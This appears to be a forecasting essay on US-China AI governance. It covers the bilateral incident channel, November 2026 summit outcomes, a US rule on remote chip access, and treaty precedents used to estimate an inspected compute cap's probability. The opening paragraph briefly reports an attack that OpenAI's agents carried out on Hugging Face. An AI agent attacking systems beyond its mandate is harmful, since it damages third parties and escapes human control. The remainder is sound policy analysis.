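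Bessent also wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. When asked about the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face, he held OpenAI's management responsible. He said AI laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

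Later that week, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the incident channel and the dialogue on "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody had explained what notice each side would give. By mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

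Such a channel is level 0 on the scale, because neither government has to report anything. It would rise to level 1 if the two countries defined what counts as an incident and made alerts compulsory. Even then, each country would depend on the other to report honestly what happened in the other's laboratories.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, makes a more detailed proposal. It suggests a coordinating group and several subgroups that would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. The paper adapts this design from the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss encounters at sea. That agreement has lasted, but China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan, and they resumed only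 in April 2024. An AI channel could fail in the same way during a crisis, when the two governments would need it most.

### What November added

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Either country could share a testing method without letting the other test its models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

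On 20 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. The two had met the day before in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told CNBC that competition between the countries would not affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

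The agreement covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but no written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account was also less specific. Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

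BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety. Without a published text, "minimum guardrails" may only loosely describe the same oral understanding. Other coverage found few concrete results. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the meeting left out chip controls.

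Trump's position is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But on the same day he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had warned in September that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

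China talks more favourably about international rules but has not offered to slow down either. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes Xi's calls for open-source AI and more help to developing countries, both of which would spread the technology further. So China's support for global governance is weak evidence that it would accept a cap.

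Some people want the talks to go further. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the bilateral dialogue to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

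### Checking who rents the chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department released a rule on data centres abroad. American export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or about 20 other places, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November.

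The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also puts the rule's threshold at about 750 chips. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, 750 chips would take about 15 days to reach the November 2025 draft agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP, and over four years to reach 10^26. The rule could therefore hinder Chinese developers of the largest models, but its threshold is nearly 50 times the draft agreement's 16-chip limit for unregistered clusters.

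A company cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large job among several small sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share work. The rule also applies to chips already in place. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it later begins providing this much computing power to such customers. Operators that already do so have 90 days to get a licence, and officials will consider applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

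Private companies do most of the checking. A chip exporter has to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who ultimately owns them. These records could show who rents the chips but not what the chips compute. If the data centre refuses to provide the information for these records, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, but recipients with American headquarters can file monthly reports instead.

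Enforcement will be difficult. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that the rule exposes an important way Chinese laboratories obtained computing power, but that its effect depends on enforcement. He cited a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand.

The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips could also face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power, and it had supported a bill to give it the authority to control this, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

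### Access in exchange for chips?

The chip rule is a condition of supply, like the nuclear suppliers' demand for full IAEA inspections, but it requires paperwork about customers and involves no international inspectors. Its main purpose is to keep computing power away from Chinese companies. The United States has not offered China more chips in return for inspections, and Greer kept chip controls out of the AI talks.

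Washington's ability to make such an offer may also be shrinking. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, but Bessent said China had ordered few because it was developing its own chips. He thought those were probably many years behind. If the gap closes, American chips will be a weaker reward for accepting inspections.

Location tracking is the proposal closest to nuclear supply conditions, since the buyer would accept continuing checks to get the hardware. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks on exported chips that governments could introduce within about a year. Tracking would help an exporter find smuggled chips, but it would not show what the chips were computing.

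China has reacted badly to the idea of tracking chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained tracking or remote shut-off features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China would probably resist a tracking system imposed by Washington alone more than one whose design both countries had examined.

In a milder example of disclosure, Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres there would have to report their AI chip imports and power use. This is level 1, but it would give a future inspectorate some of the figures needed for a first count.

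### What Washington and Beijing have let each other check

Chinese and Western researchers have begun working together on how the US and China could verify AI commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, draws on past cooperation between the two countries and compares oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It recommends that governments first turn goals such as "humans should stay in control" into concrete claims that someone can check, such as "this data centre holds 10,000 chips".

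Outside AI, China has let American inspectors examine private companies' work under financial pressure. Congress passed a law in 2020 to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if US regulators could not inspect their auditors. The Chinese authorities agreed to inspections in August 2022. More than 30 American inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, reviewing the work of two accounting firms. Their agency announced in December that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

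This was level 3 access to private firms. China had resisted these inspections for more than a decade but accepted them less than two years after the law passed. Chinese companies wanted to keep raising money in the United States, so both sides had something to gain. Accounting records are also less sensitive than military computing.

Under a 2004 understanding, American officials can also ask to visit Chinese buyers to check that they are using controlled American goods as promised, but Chinese officials arrange the visits and accompany the Americans. The visits largely stopped during the pandemic. In October 2022, Washington threatened stricter trade restrictions on companies whose governments kept blocking checks. Visits resumed, and that December Washington removed about 25 Chinese companies from its list of buyers it had been unable to verify.

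These visits are the nearest either country has come to inspecting the other's compute. They count as level 2 because China can refuse them, although refusing hurts its companies. An official might confirm that an exported server is where the buyer says it is, but the arrangement does not cover Chinese-made chips, and it gives China no similar right to visit data centres in the United States.

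## What probability do the precedents give for an inspected compute cap?

Judging by the precedents, an inspected compute cap has about a 2% chance of binding the United States and China by the end of 2031, with a plausible range from under 1% to about 9%. The chance of a cap that also covers military data centres and lasts five years is about 0.25%. Several inputs are judgements rather than counts, so the range matters more than the central figure.

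### The event and its five steps

The event to forecast is that, by 31 December 2031, an agreement is in force that:

- binds both the United States and China;
- sets an upper limit on AI compute per training run, facility or country; and
- entitles inspectors from outside each country to enter data centres there.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would count as an inspected compute cap, and so would Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes Plan A as a US-China deal in 2029, followed by a verified pause from 2035 to 2040. Reporting thresholds, company promises and caps that only satellites check would not count.

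A strong agreement would require five things to happen:

1. A cap takes effect by the deadline.
2. It comes with on-site inspections.
3. The inspections cover private data centres.
4. They also cover government and military ones.
5. The cap and the inspections are still operating five years later.

The forecast event needs only steps 1 and 2. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the probability of the event is the product of the first two.

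### Estimating rates from a few cases

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a rate from a small sample. If an outcome occurred in k of n cases, the estimated chance that it will occur in the next one is:

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Two successes in two cases give 75% instead of 100%, and no successes in five give 14% instead of zero. The rule assumes that every success rate was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. Under the same assumption, each interval below has a 90% chance of containing the true rate. The intervals also assume that the cases are independent, which many aren't, so the real uncertainty is wider.

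Laplace's rule works badly when the record is a stretch of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade, but treating it as ten yearly trials gives 48%. For S events in T years, they instead put the chance of at least one more in the next t years at:

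1 − (1 + t ÷ T)^−(S + 1)

Both formulas tend to overestimate the chance of something that has never happened. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* explains that the original rule gives an event a 50% chance in the first period, before there is any evidence. That is far too high for a treaty between rivals.

### Two decades or three?

By the count of Wan and colleagues, states concluded 19 agreements with verified compliance from 1990 to 2019, but only two of them came after 1999. If such agreements arrive at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one in five years, on any subject and between any states, is:

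using 2000–2019: 1 − e^(−5 × 2 ÷ 20) ≈ 39%

using 1990–2019: 1 − e^(−5 × 19 ÷ 30) ≈ 96%

Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 49% (interval 18–79%) for one period and 95% (89–99%) for the other. The intervals do not overlap, so the choice of period matters more than the uncertainty from having few cases.

The later period seems the better guide, because relations between the great powers today look more like those of the 2010s than those at the end of the Cold War. But if Vaynman is right that political upheaval can make rivals willing to try a closely monitored deal, a sudden change is possible. Possible occasions include the Chinese Communist Party congress due in 2027 and the change of US president due in January 2029.

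### Why failed talks belong in the count

Signed arms control agreements leave out the talks that failed over inspections. Estimating the chance of a cap from arms control in general and multiplying it by the share of agreements that have inspections would therefore give too high a probability for an inspected cap.

The correction can be large. Six of ten major agreements that limited great powers had inspections, which gives 58% under Laplace's rule. But none of eight difficult negotiations in which governments discussed inspections produced an inspected agreement within five years, which gives 10% under the same rule. The 58% estimates the chance that a cap has inspections once it exists, whereas the 10% estimates the chance that an attempt to negotiate a cap produces an inspected one within five years. It is therefore safer to estimate steps 1 and 2 together, from records that include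 failures and years without agreements.

Four reference classes allow this.

**Agreements per year.** Only one of the 19 agreements since 1990, the Chemical Weapons Convention, appears to be in force and to limit both the United States and China at home. That gives a share of 2 ÷ 21, or about 10% (interval 2–22%). This estimate also assumes a one-in-three chance that an inspected agreement between the two countries would be a compute cap rather than, say, a nuclear treaty. That figure is a judgement based on the attention both governments now give to AI. The five-year chance of such a cap is then 1.6% at the 2000–2019 rate and 9.6% at the 1990–2019 rate.

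**Pairs of nuclear powers.** Three inspected treaties (INF, START I and New START) came from the ten pairs among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. All three came from the same pair:

| Pairs | Inspected treaties | Years of record, added up | Chance of one in five years | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, 1970–2025 | 3 | 560 | 3.5% | 1–7% |
| Washington and Moscow | 3 | 56 | 29% | 11–50% |
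| The other nine | 0 | 504 | 1% | 0.1–3% |
| United States and China, 1979–2026 | 0 | 48 | 9% | 0.5–27% |

The table leaves out treaties with more than two parties, including China's 1997 border agreement. The record in the last row begins when Washington and Beijing established diplomatic relations. Its 9% is higher than the 1% in the row above only because the record is shorter, which shows how the formula exaggerates the chance of unprecedented events. With the same one-in-three judgement about the subject, the chance of a compute cap ranges from 0.3%, if the United States and China are like the other nine pairs, to about 10%, if they are like Washington and Moscow.

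**Difficult negotiations.** These are the six refusals covered earlier, with chemical weapons and intermediate-range missiles added:

| Subject and starting date | Years until an inspected agreement |
|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | 22 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 38 |
| Long-range missiles, 1964 | 27 |
| Chemical weapons, 1976 | 17 |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978 | None yet |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1981 | 6 |
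| Nuclear bomb material, 1993 | None yet |
| Biological weapons protocol, 1995 | None yet |

None succeeded within five years, so the estimate is 10% (interval 1–28%). One succeeded within ten, which gives 20% (4–43%).

The list leaves out talks that built on earlier work. For example, governments negotiated the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in about 20 months, but only after 15 years of earlier talks had failed. Counting only the final round would make arms control look much faster, but nobody knows at the time which round will be the last.

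Neither government has proposed a cap on compute, so there is no start date to count from yet. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has said how anyone would monitor compliance with their November understanding. Even people who favour the US-China dialogue disagree about whether it should aim at limits. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to lead to constraints on both countries' AI, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat the dialogue like an arms control negotiation.

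The 30% chance that serious talks on a cap begin soon enough is a judgement, and may be too high. Including it lowers the 10% estimate to 3%, and the interval to 0.2–8%.

Vaynman and Volpe's 29 episodes of dual-use technology appear to include ten with inspections, which gives a probability of 35% by Laplace's rule (interval 22–50%). None of the five episodes in their "dead zone", where they expect AI to fall, had inspections, which gives 14% (1–39%). These probabilities cover the whole life of a technology. If an episode lasts about 40 years, which is also a judgement, the chance in any five years is about 5% for all technologies and 2% for those in the dead zone. These estimates may be too high, because the episodes leave out components such as microprocessors and count agreements between any rivals.

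| Reference class | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements per year | 1.6% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Pairs of nuclear powers | 0.3% | 1.8% | 10% |
| Difficult negotiations | 0.2% | 3% | 8% |
| Technologies | 1.9% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

(The middle figure for negotiations is the estimate above. The others are geometric means, which suit numbers that differ by large factors.)

A starting point of 3% fits all four classes. Their close agreement supports that figure less than it would if the classes were independent, because the US-Russian treaties appear in several of them and two use the same guess about the subject. Chennery and colleagues list 99 verification mechanisms, but these belong to 31 agreements, so counting each mechanism as a separate case would narrow the intervals without adding much evidence.

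### What inspected agreements covered

The next table lists the cases for steps 2 to 5. A dash means that the question does not apply or that private companies were not an issue.

| Agreement | On-site inspections | Private sites | Military sites | Lasted five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–36 | No | – | – | – |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | No | – | – | – |
| SALT I, 1972 | No | – | – | – |
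| Biological Weapons Convention | No | – | – | – |
| INF Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conventional forces in Europe | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| START I | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China's 1997 border agreement | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| New START | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Euratom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| NPT safeguards | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
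| Nuclear powers' voluntary offers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| India's separation plan | Yes | – | No | Yes |
| 2015 Iran deal | Yes | – | No | No |

**Inspections.** The first ten agreements limited what great powers could build, test or deploy, and six had inspections:

(6 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2) ≈ 58% (interval 35–80%)

The rate of six in ten is more than twice the 24% for all arms control agreements, many of which gave outsiders little to inspect. The ten cases exclude treaties that never took effect, such as the 1996 test ban, and the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which had no inspections of its own because START I was still in force. Four of the six inspected agreements grew out of the rivalry between Washington and Moscow. If those four count as one case, and SALT I and the 1963 test ban as another, the rate falls to three in six, or 50% (23–77%).

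**Private sites.** Inspections covered private companies in six of the seven agreements where the question arose:

(6 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2) ≈ 78% (interval 53–95%)

New START is the exception, since it dropped monitoring of rocket factories. The count leaves out the draft biological protocol, which drug companies opposed and never became a treaty. Corporate opposition is therefore more likely to prevent an agreement than to produce one that exempts companies. Private companies own most AI chips, and an inspected cap that exempted them would achieve little, so 90% seems a better estimate for compute, though this adjustment is a judgement.

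**Government and military sites.** Here the answer depends on what the agreement limits. Inspectors could visit military sites under all five agreements that limited military forces or their weapons directly, which gives 86% (interval 61–99%). Among the six that covered dual-use technology, only the Chemical Weapons Convention reached them:

(1 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 25% (interval 5–52%)

AI compute is dual-use, so 25% is the closer match. A cap that exempted armies would leave an obvious way to cheat, but the computers of armies and intelligence agencies hold unusually sensitive secrets. The 25% estimate assumes that these two considerations roughly cancel out, which is also a judgement. Civilian government sites would be easier to include, as is the case under nuclear safeguards.

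### Counting states or counting compute

These rates don't use the share of states that accept a treaty, because that share can be high while most of the technology is not covered. The Additional Protocol is in force in about three-quarters of states without nuclear weapons. But none of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and zero in five gives a probability of 14% under Laplace's rule. All five belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives 86%.

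For compute the difference could be extreme. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the United States to have 62.8% of the world's AI computing performance at the start of 2028. If so, a cap that every country except the United States accepted would cover:

100% − 62.8% ≈ 37% of the world's AI compute

Measured by number of states, acceptance would be above 99%. But a compute cap depends on two large countries, and the chance that many small countries would sign is weak evidence of whether those two would.

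Other countries might see such a cap as a way for Washington and Beijing to protect their lead. In a survey for the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 43% of respondents said that a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capabilities. That effect could make a cap more attractive to the two governments, much as the NPT suited states that already had nuclear weapons.

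### Would it last five years?

The cases for this step are the agreements between rivals. Five of those in the table lasted at least five years: the INF Treaty, the treaty on conventional forces, START I, New START and China's border agreement. The Iran deal did not, because the United States left little more than two years after it took effect. Two deals with North Korea add one success, from 1994 to 2002, and one failure, from 2007 to 2009:

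(6 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 70% (interval 45–90%)

This leaves out arrangements such as Euratom and the voluntary offers, which ask less of a country or involve only friendly states.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends a first term of five years for a compute limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it expire as planned after the fifth year. A member could leave earlier if extraordinary events required it, with four months' notice, compared with six months under START I. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far, because members would need time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

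Gan's model suggests that a pause in AI development may become harder to keep up as time passes. In his example, the weaker country starts six months behind, and both countries stop making their AI more capable. Their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. The model then works like this:

1. At the start, the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader.
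2. With more chips it could work faster, so after two years it would need only 5.7 months.
3. The leader has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so it takes more monitoring to deter it.
4. When that monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating, they no longer have enough reason to continue.

In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both sides also carry out safety research that the other can verify, cooperation is worthwhile for 25.5 months. Cooperation is worthwhile for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never worthwhile if monitoring costs twice as much.

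None of these comes close to 60 months. But Gan assumed many of the inputs or took them from a scenario, and he presents the numbers as illustrations. He also models a pause in which the number of chips keeps growing, so a cap on each country's total compute would remove much of the problem. On the other hand, his monitoring costs include only resources, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Lowering the five-year survival rate from 70% to 50% is a judgement that gives his argument some weight.

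### Adjusting for the features of compute

The 3% starting point comes from technologies that differ from compute in ways that could raise or lower the chance of a cap. Every multiplier in this table is a judgement:

| Feature | Multiplier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated supply and large sites | × 1.5 | Inspectors could count many of the chips |
| Better algorithms | × 0.7 | The cap would have to keep falling |
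| Cost to companies | × 0.5 | Developers would have to train smaller models |
| Unproven monitoring tools | × 0.7 | The best tools may arrive only in the 2030s |
| Fear of a shared catastrophe | × 2 | Both countries could lose from an uncontrolled AI |

3% × 1.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 2 ≈ 2.2%

The multiplier for concentrated supply could be larger. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, write that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. They estimate that the first verification hardware would cost under $10 billion, and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1–1% more. However, governments might not declare every large data centre.

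The multiplier for fear is the most uncertain. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a cap would take AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, and he thinks this would make them more willing to accept burdensome verification. Neither president seems to take AI that seriously yet. VOA quotes President Trump calling the technology "almost completely good", though it also reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A serious accident could quickly increase support for a cap, but it could also make each government more determined to stay ahead.

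The estimate has no separate multiplier for current American opposition to global regulation, because the older record already includes many years in which governments opposed limits they later signed.

Applying only the two favourable multipliers to the starting point gives 9%, and applying only the three unfavourable ones gives 0.7%. These are the ends of the plausible range. The full chain is:

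| Step | Rate from past cases | After judgement | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A cap by the end of 2031 | 5% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2. With inspections | 58% | 58% | 2.2% |
| 3. Covering private data centres | 78% | 90% | 2.0% |
| 4. Covering government and military ones | 25% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 5. Lasting five years | 70% | 50% | 0.25% |

The figures for step 1 come from dividing the joint estimates for steps 1 and 2 by 58%. Starting from 9% at step 2 instead of 2.2% would raise the final probability to 1%. The biggest drop after step 2 comes from including military sites, so an agreement that exempted them would be about four times as likely, though much easier to evade.

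### How published forecasts compare

In June 2026, 144 Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. If the chance per year stays constant, that implies about 17% for the five years to the end of 2031. Such an agreement might not cap compute or allow inspections. With the 58% rate for inspections, and a judgement that half of such agreements would use a compute cap, the forecast becomes:

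17% × 58% × 50% ≈ 5%

That is about twice the central estimate from the precedents but well within the range. The forecasters may know more about AI, or they may give too little weight to how rarely rivals accept inspectors.

Older forecasts about treaties are higher because weaker treaties would count. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) counts a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, so one that required only reports might qualify. In July 2025 the forecast was 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. A month later, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035 for the same question, from only 22 forecasters.

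Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is instead about whether the two countries will sign such a treaty. In January 2025, 19 forecasters gave 35% by 2030 and 71% by 2040. Signing is easier than joining, but some of the difference may be chance with so few forecasters.

Another Metaculus forecast makes the 17% look high. In June 2026, 106 forecasters gave a 39.9% chance that the United States would restrict compute capacity before 2050. Spread evenly, that is about 10% for any five-year period. The United States could hardly accept an international compute cap without restricting compute at home, so the chance of a cap by 2031 should be below 10%. That limit doesn't yet account for the chance that China would refuse a cap or that either country would refuse inspectors.
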